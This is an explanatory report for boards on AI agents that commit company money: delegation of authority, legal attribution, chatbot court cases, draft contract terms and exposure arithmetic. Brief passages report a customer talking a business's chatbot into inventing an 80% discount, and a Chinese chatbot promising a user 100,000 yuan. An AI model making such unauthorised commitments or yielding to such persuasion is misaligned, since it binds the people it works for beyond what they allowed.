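# Board assurance that no AI system can commit a company's money without human review

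## What it means for an AI system to commit a company

Companies now let AI systems deal directly with suppliers and customers, sometimes in ways that leave the company owing something. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, such as placing an order. Calling a system an agent implies nothing about its legal status. A commitment is any act that leaves the company owing money, goods, services or performance, whether it is a payment, an order, an accepted contract term or a promise to a customer. To bind the company is to create a commitment that the other party can enforce. A board that wants assurance that no AI system can commit the company's money without human review is asking about all of these acts. The most it can get is reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence based on evidence.

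In the three ordinary cases below, we assume that the law treats the system's act as the company's own, which lawyers call attribution.

- A purchasing agent finds that stock of a bearing is low and orders $4,000 worth. Once the supplier accepts, the company owes the supplier $4,000 and must take delivery, even if the stock count was wrong.
- A customer-service agent tells a customer that she will get $300 back for a late delivery. The company owes the customer $300. No money has moved yet, and the finance department may have no record of the promise.
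- An office assistant, which an employee uses for errands, signs the company up for an online transcription service and clicks "accept". The company owes the supplier a monthly fee, plus whatever else the terms contain: perhaps a twelve-month minimum, or an indemnity (a promise to cover the supplier's losses).

The US model law on electronic transactions already has a category for programs that act "without review or action by an individual". The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* counts automated procurement and online subscription sign-ups as examples.

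Only the stock order looks like spending on the day it is placed. A company that checks only payments will miss the refund until the customer claims it, and the subscription until the first charge.

### Where the power to commit comes from

Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large US companies, the board manages the business or directs those who do, and officers get their titles and duties from the bylaws or a board resolution. Officers then delegate some of their power to their subordinates. The delegation of authority, a document the board approves, records who may commit the company to what, and up to what amount. For example, it might allow a plant manager to sign purchase orders up to $50,000 but reserve all leases for the finance chief. The limits should follow from the company's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the board has agreed to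 accept.

An AI agent does not join this chain the way a new manager would. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, and Kleinberger (2011), in a text on US agency law, holds that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as a go-between. A company can still decide what its software may do in its name. Whoever had the power to make that decision is responsible for it and for the result.

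Two kinds of authority matter here, because a company can owe money on either.

Actual authority is the power the company has given someone to commit it. A buyer with a $25,000 limit has actual authority to place a $20,000 order but not a $30,000 one.

Apparent authority is the power that an outsider reasonably believes a company has given someone, based on what the company said or did. If the company has paid for a buyer's $30,000 orders for years without complaint, the supplier has good reason to think the next one is authorized too. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, from a summary of US common law that courts often cite, requires the outsider's belief to be "traceable to the principal's manifestations", where the principal is the party on whose behalf someone acts. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, likewise states that apparent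 agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent.

The consultancy Thoughtworks applies the distinction to AI agents with the example of two systems that have identical technical limits. If one is called "Junior Clerk" and the other "VP of Procurement", a supplier may reasonably expect quite different things of them. Thoughtworks is a little loose in saying that apparent authority rests on the agent's "title and behavior", since behaviour alone would not be enough under the Ninth Circuit's instruction. But the company chooses the title, the letterhead and whether to include a notice that orders need a person's confirmation. It can therefore give an agent a good deal of apparent authority by accident, even though the agent cannot acquire it just by claiming it.

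### A hypothetical manufacturer, and the terms for its controls

A hypothetical manufacturer with annual revenue of $500m and pre-tax profit of $40m will help explain the remaining terms. Its AI purchasing agent places 200 orders every working day, averaging $1,500 each, for a daily total of $300,000. The agent may place any order up to $25,000. Over 250 working days a year, it commits $75m, which is 15% of revenue and nearly twice the profit.

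- Standing approval is permission that the company gives in advance for a class of commitments, so that no person looks at each one. At the hypothetical manufacturer, every order up to $25,000 goes to the supplier under a standing approval.
- Prior review is the examination of one particular commitment, before it takes effect, by a person who can refuse it. A buyer who opens a $30,000 order, compares it with the production plan and then releases or rejects it has carried out a prior review.
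- A preventive control stops a commitment before it takes effect: the ordering software refuses to transmit anything above $25,000.
- A detective control finds a commitment afterwards: a report on Monday lists last week's orders from suppliers that the company had never used before.
- A cumulative cap limits the total that a system may commit in a period, whatever the size of each item. Without one, 200 orders at the limit would come to $5m in a single day, an eighth of the hypothetical manufacturer's annual pre-tax profit.
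- Segregation of duties divides a transaction so that no one person or system can request, approve and execute it. The agent that raises an order cannot also add a supplier to the approved list or release the payment.

Companies built segregation of duties around people with separate logins, and they can easily lose it when they give one piece of software all the logins. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments. Each permission may look sensible to the person who grants it, but together they let the system invent a supplier and pay it.

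### Four arrangements that all go by "human in the loop"

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for at least four different arrangements. Only one of them is prior review.

| What the person does | At the hypothetical manufacturer | Does a person examine this order before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each item | A buyer opens every order and releases or refuses it | Yes |
| Approves a class in advance | The purchasing director permits all orders up to $25,000 | No; the director examined a rule |
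| Watches and can stop | A supervisor follows the orders on a screen and can suspend the agent | Not as a rule; the supervisor may catch one in time |
| Checks afterwards | Internal audit samples last month's orders | No |

KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), a briefing for boards, uses "human on the loop" to mean that people oversee how the system operates and step in when something falls outside set limits, without approving every decision first. KPMG expects companies to move this way as agents become more reliable, and asks that the move be deliberate and that management show it works in practice. That may well be sensible, but a company that makes this change can no longer tell its board that a person reviews every commitment, and the board should hear about the change when it happens.

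The move can also happen without anyone deciding on it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had changed how they supervised the agent, not stopped supervising it. It considers good oversight to mean being able to intervene when it matters, which does not require approving every action.

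This argument is persuasive for programming, where a user can usually undo a bad edit, but it applies less well to purchasing. Suspending the agent prevents further orders, but the company still owes for any order a supplier has already accepted. A supervisor at the hypothetical manufacturer, which sends out 200 orders a day, would have to notice the wrong one after the agent decides to place it and before the supplier accepts it. If ordering and acceptance are both automated, the supervisor may have only seconds.

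In practice, companies mix these arrangements. Thoughtworks describes an agent with standing approval to negotiate purchases up to $10,000. Larger purchases need prior review, so the platform pauses them and sends them to a supervisor for sign-off. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* describes corporate cards that let agents pay vendors and book travel within spending limits and merchant restrictions, without an employee entering payment details each time. Purchases within those limits also have standing approval, although a company can add an approval step to its policy. In a more extreme experiment in April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent a shop lease in San Francisco, a bank account with $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. According to Thoughtworks, the agent bought inventory and hired staff, and a person later ratified the hiring.

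### How far companies let AI agents transact in 2026

Many of the large percentages reported for AI agents describe plans or expectations. Accounting Today's *AI agents managing 25-75% of finance and accounting tasks for many CFOs* cites Deloitte's finding that 74% of companies plan to deploy AI agents within two years, while 23% use them at least moderately now. Neither figure is limited to work that commits money. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Is financial services ready for agentic payments* reports that 85% of respondents in financial services believe agents will initiate and execute payments for consumers, which is a forecast about other people's behaviour.

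Companies answer more cautiously when asked what they would permit. *What businesses really think about agentic payments* (2026), by the payments firm GoCardless, reports a survey of 300 UK businesses about payments that a customer's AI agent starts. Two in five wanted to approve every payment action themselves (prior review), and 21% would accept recurring permissions with a cap (standing approval). PYMNTS found that 52% of finance chiefs would let autonomous AI recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, but fewer than a third would let it reallocate budgets.

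For Avalara's *Agents of Change*, Censuswide surveyed more than 1,500 finance leaders in four countries in June 2026. The Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?* reports that in all seven processes covered, the most common arrangement was for the AI to recommend and a person to approve. The share of respondents whose agents act autonomously, with people reviewing only the exceptions, was 10% in procurement, 11% in accounts payable and 19% in financial planning, the highest of the seven. Avalara sells AI agents for tax work, and every respondent's company had deployed, piloted or evaluated agents in the past year, so the autonomous share is probably lower among companies in general.

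PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* found that almost no companies let AI agents act. In May 2026, PYMNTS surveyed 60 technology executives at US companies with at least $1bn in revenue. Every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms restricted agents to looking things up. No company allowed fully autonomous action. Only 5% of retailers let agents execute actions at all, with human approval, and in a sample of 60 that can be three firms at most. The two surveys don't really conflict, because one covers mostly mid-sized companies that had already tried agents and the other covers large goods companies. "Autonomous apart from exceptions" is also a lower bar than "fully autonomous".

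Both depend on executives knowing what their systems can do. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, Agustin Huerta of the software firm Globant agrees that few organisations give agents much freedom to act. But Jordan Mauriello of the technology supplier SHI describes people who widen an agent's permissions to solve one problem and then forget to narrow them again, which no survey of executives will detect.

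Direct evidence of use is thinner, and most of it comes from companies that sell the technology. Anthropic examined about a million actions that agents took through its models in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half were software engineering, and finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, a category in which Anthropic includes sending an email to a customer. Anthropic also estimated that 73% had a human in the loop "in some way". That could describe several of the arrangements in the table above, so the figure does not measure how often a person reviewed an action before it was taken. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades it saw were real.

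Payment records are firmer evidence, but they cover a narrow area. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports about $15.0m in 109.6m transactions through x402, a protocol for payments between machines, from May 2025 to 21 April 2026, after removing the test and sham activity it could identify. The average is about 14 cents per transaction (Visa calls it a fraction of a cent, which is inconsistent with its own totals). The hypothetical manufacturer's agent would commit the $15.0m total in 50 working days. But ordinary purchase orders do not go through x402, so its low total is weak evidence about corporate purchasing. When Visa predicted earlier that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season, its work with partners had produced hundreds of controlled live transactions.

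The supply of tools has grown much faster than any of this. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracks 177,000 published tools for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Tools that take actions, as opposed to reading or reasoning, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though the data do not show whether anyone ran them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts 46 published servers for that standard that could execute payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Many of them are for cryptocurrency, where a transfer may be impossible to reverse. A company may not have connected any of these servers, but an employee who wants to let an AI office assistant make payments now has many to choose from.

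## When the law holds a company to what its AI system did

The bearing order, the refund promise and the transcription subscription described above all depend on the assumption that the law treats an AI system's act as the company's own. That is usually right in ordinary business dealings, but a court would first ask whether a contract formed, then whether the system's act counts as the company's, and finally whether the company has a defence that undoes the contract. A company may also have to pay without a contract, because its system told someone something false.

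Two orders at the hypothetical manufacturer will help to test the rules.

- **The $24,000 order.** The purchasing agent misreads a stock record and orders $24,000 worth of bearings when the plant needs $2,400 worth. This is under the agent's $25,000 limit, so the order goes straight to the supplier.
- **The $40,000 order.** A manager raises the limit in the ordering software to $50,000 for one urgent purchase and forgets to lower it again. A week later the agent places a $40,000 order, which the delegation of authority does not allow.

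In both cases the supplier accepts before anyone at the manufacturer has looked at the order.

### Whether a contract formed

A contract normally forms when one party makes an offer and the other accepts it. Offer and acceptance both express what a party intends, but it is not obvious what a company intends when software acts for it. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, acknowledges in the guide to its model law on the subject that it may be hard to explain why an AI system acted as it did, or to trace the act to the will of a particular party.

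US legislatures settled much of this a generation ago. Almost every state has enacted a model law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, one state's version of the Act's rules on automated transactions, allows two "electronic agents" (the Act's term for programs that act without a person's review) to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program and a person can also form one if the person is free to refuse and has reason to know that their actions will cause the program to complete the deal. The $24,000 order therefore forms a contract even though nobody at the manufacturer saw it, whether the supplier's own software or a sales clerk accepts it.

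However, Section 14 only removes an objection. A contract "may" form in this way, but ordinary contract law decides whether one did and what its terms are. A court could still find that a chatbot's remark was too vague to be an offer, or that the parties never agreed on a price.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, so long as the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Act does not explain how to decide whether an action is attributable, so that question must be analyzed separately.

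For other countries, the closest thing to a common rule is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024. Article 5 prevents a court from denying a contract's validity "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened". The same rule applies to a single act by the system, such as changing or cancelling an order. The Model Law also covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can respond differently to the same input. This matters for AI agents because the older statutes date from a time when business software mostly followed fixed rules.

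The Model Law binds nobody until a state enacts it, and no record shows that any state has. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly recommended only that states give it favourable consideration. A secretariat note from UNCITRAL (2025) lists it among the model laws for which no state reported action during 2024. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September has no column for it. UNCITRAL relies on states to report new laws, so an enactment could be missing from these records.

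That may change. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce has influenced legislation in 87 states. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a draft statute meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including the Model Law. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, the European Union is considering several options, ranging from writing the Model Law into EU legislation to publishing optional model contract terms for companies. The European Commission lists a November 2025 study of AI-enabled contracting among its preparatory work.

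### Whose act it was

Article 7 of the Model Law has the clearest rule on attribution. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated system's action was. If they have not, the law attributes the action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change that. This default rule would attribute both orders to the hypothetical manufacturer, including the one that its agent got wrong by a factor of ten.

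Article 7 attributes a system's actions to its user, not its developer. A manufacturer that rents a purchasing agent from a software company to buy bearings is still the user. A later section covers whether the manufacturer can recover its loss from the software company.

The US rule is more general. Under the Uniform Act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side may prove this in any manner. The Act's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. On this view, the company is responsible for an order from the purchasing agent, just as it would be for an order form that its printer filled in with the wrong quantity.

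The office assistant that clicked "accept" is a harder case, because it is unclear, even under Article 7, whether its user is the company or the employee. If the employee had the power to buy a subscription, it should make little difference that software did the clicking for her. If she had no such power, the supplier would need to show that the company led it to believe she did. The AI system's involvement doesn't help either side.

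### Apparent authority when the agent is software

The natural doctrine to apply when an AI system exceeds its limits is apparent authority, which lawyers developed for people. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the *Restatement of Agency*, which defines agency as a relationship in which one "person" agrees that another "person" will act on his behalf and under his control, and the other consents. Software does not fit this definition because it is not a person and cannot consent.

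Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that courts can apply apparent authority to chatbots without treating them as legal persons, because the doctrine depends on what the business led its customers to believe. The business chose to put the chatbot on its website, under its brand, in an official customer-service role. Customers cannot tell an authorized promise from an unauthorized one, while the business can test, limit and monitor the chatbot. Hinojosa therefore concludes that the business should bear the cost of the chatbot's errors.

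This fits the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, since installing the chatbot was the company's own act. But the analogy to a human agent is incomplete, because an agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the party he misled, and his employer can discipline or sue him. Software can't pay compensation or be disciplined or sued, so the whole loss must fall on either the company or the counterparty.

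A court could also skip agency law and treat the system as a tool, as the commentary on the Uniform Act does. The choice matters because agency law sometimes favors the company. If the purchasing agent that placed the $40,000 order is a tool, the order is the manufacturer's, and the agent's internal limit does not affect attribution. If the agent is like an employee, the supplier must show that it reasonably believed the agent could place an order of that size. A supplier that the manufacturer had told about the $25,000 limit could not show this, but one that knew nothing of the limit and had filled larger orders from the same company before probably could.

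Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying the problems with AI agents: they may hold information that the people they work for don't have, they exercise discretion, and it can be unclear whose interests they serve. He is less confident about the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which might not work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

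The difficulty of monitoring an AI agent is a serious problem for the company trying to control it, but a poor reason to make suppliers bear the loss. If the company that chose the agent cannot monitor it, a supplier who sees only the purchase order is even less able to.

### What courts have decided so far

Courts have ruled on automated systems, but none of the four decisions here involves an AI agent that bought something for a company. The closest is *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore Court of Appeal decision about software that followed fixed rules.

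Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through an algorithm. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine interrupted the flow of new orders. This left B2C2's software without the market prices it needed, so it fell back on a price its programmer had set in advance of ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate. At the same time, Quoine's platform was closing out the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it automatically bought ether for them at that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

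The exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible, so Quoine had to argue that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. But no person at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore considered what the programmer knew or believed from when he wrote the software up to the time of the trades, because the software did only what he had told it to do. The majority did not find that he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and it upheld B2C2's claim for breach of contract. One judge dissented, saying that any reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that the law should allow the trades to be reversed.

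*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) involved far less money. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could travel first and claim a discounted bereavement fare within 90 days. He followed this advice, and the airline refused the claim because its policy did not allow discounts after travel. According to Hinojosa, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information, without reasonable care, to someone who relies on it and loses money. It awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

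By contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China did not hold a developer to its chatbot's promise. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that a user named Liang asked a chatbot about universities in June 2025 and got the wrong location for a campus. When he objected, the chatbot offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court held that AI lacks legal capacity and cannot make a "legally recognized" expression of intent, so the promise was not a binding offer from the developer. It also found that the developer was not at fault for the false information, since its user agreement and disclaimers had warned that answers might be inaccurate. Neither side appealed.

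In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm heard a case about a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose two managing directors are doctors. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a consumer organization complained that the chatbot falsely described the doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. It held the two directors responsible for the chatbot's statements, whatever data had gone into it, and ordered an end to the false claims. Because the case fell under German unfair competition law, the consumer organization did not have to prove a contract or a loss, and the court did not have to decide an amount of money. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new.

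### Why the outcomes differ

Much of the difference between these cases comes from the kind of claim. Only B2C2 won on a contract that software had made. Air Canada had to pay for careless information from its chatbot, and Aesthetify had to stop misleading consumers. Neither the Air Canada nor the Aesthetify decision holds that a chatbot's promise is itself a contract.

The amount owed can depend on whether the claim is for breach of contract or negligent misrepresentation. If the customer-service agent's promise of $300 for a late delivery is part of a contract, the customer can claim $300. If her only claim is for negligent misrepresentation, she can claim what she lost by relying on the promise, which could be nothing if she did nothing differently because of it.

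It also matters what the company had set the system up to do. B2C2 used its software to trade, and Air Canada used its chatbot to tell customers about fares. The developer in Hangzhou had not put its chatbot online to bet on its own accuracy, and few users would think it had. The court gave a much broader reason, that AI cannot express a legally recognized intent. On that reasoning, an AI purchasing agent's order might not bind anyone in China. But a supplier would answer that the manufacturer expressed its own intent when it set the agent up to buy bearings and told suppliers to expect its orders. Liang could not make that argument about his 100,000 yuan, so the ruling is weak authority on corporate purchasing.

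Written terms also helped decide two of the cases. Quoine's own rules made trades irreversible, and the Hangzhou developer had disclaimers. Hinojosa argues that courts should not let companies escape liability through standard disclaimers, particularly when the chatbot is presented as an official service. A general warning that answers may be inaccurate seems weak protection for a company whose customer-service system exists to answer customers' questions about their orders.

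DLA Piper sees the Canadian and German decisions as possible signs of a trend towards effectively holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, for what chatbots say on their websites. That may be right, but two decisions are weak evidence of a trend, and the German one can still be appealed. The Canadian tribunal based its award on a lack of reasonable care, so calling the liability strict goes further than its reasoning. The Hangzhou court found no fault and dismissed the claim.

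As of 15 June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar case decided by a US court. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over its shopping agent concerns access to Amazon's computers, not whether an agent's purchases form contracts. US law has clear statutes on contract formation and general principles for attributing a system's actions to a company, but almost no court decisions apply either to modern AI.

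### Defences and their limits

When a company regrets an order, the first defences it thinks of will usually be the ones that work least well. Under section 14 and article 5, the lack of human review is not a sufficient defence. Blaming the system fared badly in British Columbia and in Hamm. California has gone further. DLA Piper describes a 2025 statute, AB 316, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in civil cases that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and how the parties should share the fault.

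**Mistake** is a narrow defence. Under US common law, a company that alone made a mistake can usually escape a contract only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, seriously affected the bargain, and was not a risk the company had taken on. It must also show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

The manufacturer would struggle to meet this test for the $24,000 order, because a supplier that receives an order for bearings from a manufacturer has no obvious reason to suspect anything. The manufacturer's best argument would rest on its past orders. If it had ordered about $2,400 worth every month for years, a tenfold increase might have given the supplier reason to ask. The argument is weaker if its orders vary a lot. A court could also decide that a company that lets software order without review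 has accepted the risk of this kind of error.

**What the other side knew** is also central to article 8 of the Model Law. The article stops the other party from relying on an automated act if the company could not reasonably have expected the act and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. UNCITRAL printed the article in brackets as an option for states that want a specific rule on unexpected acts, so a state could enact the rest of the Model Law without it. The parties can also agree that the article will not apply.

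A careless company might not meet the first of those conditions. If the purchasing agent had misread stock records twice before and the manufacturer had kept using it unchanged, a third misreading would be hard to call unexpected. The other condition raises the problem that divided the judges in *Quoine*, because the supplier's side may also be automated. The test in article 8 covers what the supplier "could reasonably be expected to have known", so a supplier would not necessarily be safe just because its software accepted the order before any employee saw it.

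*Quoine* is less useful for AI agents than for programs that follow fixed rules. The court could consider what B2C2's programmer had in mind because he had chosen the price himself. Neither the developers of an AI agent nor the company using it chooses the price or quantity of each order. A court might instead consider what the person who wrote the agent's instructions had in mind, or what employees thought when they learned of the order, but the law on this is unsettled.

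US law has a separate rule for input errors, but it protects people who deal with machines. Under the Uniform Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the company promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. A customer who types 100 when she means 10 could cancel her order with the hypothetical manufacturer's sales system this way, but the manufacturer cannot use the rule to cancel its own agent's mistaken order.

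The defence of **lack of authority** depends on what the counterparty had reason to believe. In a UK incident that Hinojosa discusses, a customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small business's chatbot to invent a discount and then raise it to 80%. He placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled it and refunded his deposit. The story comes from an anonymous Reddit post, and no court considered it. But the defence is strongest on facts like these, because someone who has spent an hour persuading a chatbot to lower a price can hardly claim to believe that the company offers that price to its customers.

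With the $40,000 order, by contrast, the supplier did nothing to cause the order and could not see the delegation of authority. If the manufacturer had never told the supplier about a limit, the limit would probably not protect the manufacturer. The manufacturer can also lose the defence by its later conduct. For example, using the bearings after it discovers the problem may amount to approving the order.

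### Agreeing the rules in advance

Article 7 gives priority to the parties' own agreement. Even where no state has enacted it, companies that trade with each other regularly can agree on who bears the effects of an automated order. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for such terms. They are preparing it for the European Law Institute (ELI), in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that ELI's governing bodies have not approved or adopted.

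The terms are for contracts between businesses. Two companies could put them in a framework agreement that governs all their later orders, or an online marketplace could put them in its rules for buyers and sellers. The starting point is that whoever uses an automated system bears the legal effects of what it does. The parties can then make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", and much depends on how they define it. The drafters offer three definitions:

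- an act outside the parameters or purposes that the contract sets for the system;
- an act that it was not reasonable for the parties to expect, given the nature of the system and what the contract allows it to do;
- an act that departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set for the system in accordance with the contract.

Suppose the manufacturer and its supplier have agreed that the purchasing agent may order up to $25,000 of bearings at a time. The table shows how each definition might apply to the two orders, and to a third in which the agent ignores a private instruction to stay below $10,000 with this supplier.

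| Order | Outside what the contract allows? | Unreasonable for the parties to expect? | Departs from the user's own settings or objectives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000, after the manager forgot to restore the limit | Yes | Probably | Doubtful, because the manager had raised the setting |
| $24,000, when the plant needs $2,400 worth | No | Arguable | Yes, if the agent's objective was to buy what the plant needs |
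| $12,000, against a private instruction to stay below $10,000 | No | Probably not | Probably, if the instruction counts as a setting under the contract |

A definition based on the contract's limits is the easiest to prove, since both sides have the document, but it would not cover the $24,000 order. A definition based on the user's settings would protect the buyer from more of its agent's errors. But the supplier cannot see those settings, so it would accept orders without knowing which ones the buyer could later disown. A supplier with any bargaining power will probably resist this second definition.

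The draft also requires each party to keep its system's settings in line with the contract. The manager who raised the limit to $50,000 would have put the manufacturer in breach of that requirement. So even if the contract excused the manufacturer from the $40,000 order, the supplier might have a claim for whatever the breach cost it.

The draft offers several versions of what happens after an unexpected outcome. In the simplest, the user does not bear the outcome's effects and need not give notice. In another, the user must object promptly, and both parties then review the act and may agree to release the user, which gives the user little protection if the supplier refuses. A third version excuses the user, who must promptly tell the other side that it does not want to be bound, but also lets the user keep the deal if it prefers. For example, a buyer whose agent ordered too much steel just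 before prices rose would almost certainly keep the order. The last version also excuses the user if it gives prompt notice, and expressly states that the exception no longer applies without such notice.

If the contract requires prompt notice, the company's legal position depends on how quickly it finds the order. The draft does not define "promptly". The hypothetical manufacturer's Monday report covers only new suppliers, so an oversized order from an existing supplier would not appear in it.

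Two more of the draft's terms could surprise a company that signs them carelessly. The first lets the parties list which automated systems may be used under the contract. If an employee then orders through an AI assistant that is not on the list, one version of the term makes the company bear the effects of the order and compensate the other side for its losses. It can also take away the company's right to plead that the outcome was unexpected. Under the second, both parties promise not to challenge an order solely because no authorized person supervised it.

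These terms bind only the parties who sign them, so they don't cover a customer who relies on a chatbot or a supplier that has no framework agreement with the company. The drafters also expect any version for consumer contracts to need changes, partly because of the rules on unfair terms.

### What the board can and cannot rely on

None of the statutes or model rules above makes lack of human review a defence in itself. A director who hears that an order went through unreviewed should start by assuming that the company owes the money, then check whether the contract has some other defect.

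An internal limit may not help either. The hypothetical manufacturer's $25,000 limit can protect it if the ordering software blocks larger orders or if the supplier knows that the agent has no authority to place them. When the agent placed the $40,000 order, the software limit was $50,000 and the supplier did not know about the $25,000 limit. The delegation of authority still set the limit at $25,000, which may help the manufacturer deal with the manager but gives it little to use against the supplier.

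A company can easily tell suppliers about the limit, for instance in a framework agreement or in a notice on every purchase order. But the notice stops protecting the company if the company regularly pays for orders above the limit that nobody confirmed.

The answers also depend on which country's law governs the contract, so they may differ between suppliers in different countries. The general counsel should be able to tell the board which law governs the largest supply contracts, whether those contracts have terms on automated orders, and which suppliers know the agent's limits.

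## Why unreviewed commitments are a matter for the board

The board's concern is how much could go wrong before anyone notices. The hypothetical manufacturer's purchasing agent places about 50,000 orders a year. No board would want to look at a single $1,500 order for bearings, whether a person or software placed it, but software can commit money faster than people can follow and repeat one mistake across thousands of transactions. The company may still owe money under the resulting contracts long after someone has fixed the fault. Counterparties can also talk an agent into bad deals, and the records may not show who authorized them.

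### Speed

Companies automated commitments long before they had AI agents, and the best-known failure was at Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost about $460m in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock market, but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function. On the eighth server the switch still turned on that function, so the server kept sending orders without checking whether earlier ones had already filled the customer's request. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

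Knight's staff were at work while this happened, and they made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the old function started up there too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed those emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Within a week the firm needed $400m from outside investors to survive. (A later section covers the market-access rule that the Commission applied.)

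Knight's software followed fixed rules, so the case is no evidence of how well an AI agent judges a purchase. But the same arithmetic applies to any system that commits money without prior review:

exposure = amount per item × items per hour × hours until someone stops it

If a fault made the manufacturer's agent send an order at its $25,000 limit every ten seconds, the agent would place 360 orders an hour, worth $9m. It would commit the equivalent of a full year's pre-tax profit, $40m, in about four and a half hours. The limit would not stop any of these orders, because each one is within the standing approval.

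Auditors treat an error as material if it is large enough that it could change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of pre-tax profit, a figure the international auditing standard on materiality also gives as an example for a manufacturer. For this company the threshold is $2m, which the faulty agent would commit with 80 orders in a little over 13 minutes. The comparison is only of scale, since an unwanted order that the company records correctly is not an error in the accounts.

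One order every ten seconds is an extreme case. The agent normally places 25 orders an hour over an eight-hour day, and some suppliers would run out of stock or reach their credit limit for the manufacturer well before the orders totalled $40m. The loss would also be smaller than the exposure, because the manufacturer could use some of the bearings and perhaps return others. When Knight stopped its system, it had bought about $3.5bn of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15bn it did not have, and it lost about 7% of the combined amount. The manufacturer might lose more than 7%, since surplus bearings are harder to sell than shares.

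A slower fault can do as much damage if it takes longer to find. If a misplaced decimal point turned every $1,500 order into a $15,000 order, the orders would still be under the limit, and the agent working at its usual pace would create an exposure of $375,000 an hour. The total would pass $2m before the end of the first day and reach $15m after a five-day week. The Monday report on new suppliers would not list orders placed with existing ones.

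The delegation of authority usually contains only the first number in the formula. The hypothetical manufacturer's board approved $25,000 per order without anyone approving the $9m an hour that could result. That figure also depends on a setting in the ordering software and on how closely someone is watching, and the board may never have asked about either.

### One error, many transactions

A human buyer who misreads a stock record places one bad order, and another buyer would probably read the record correctly. An AI agent that misreads one record may misread every record in the same format.

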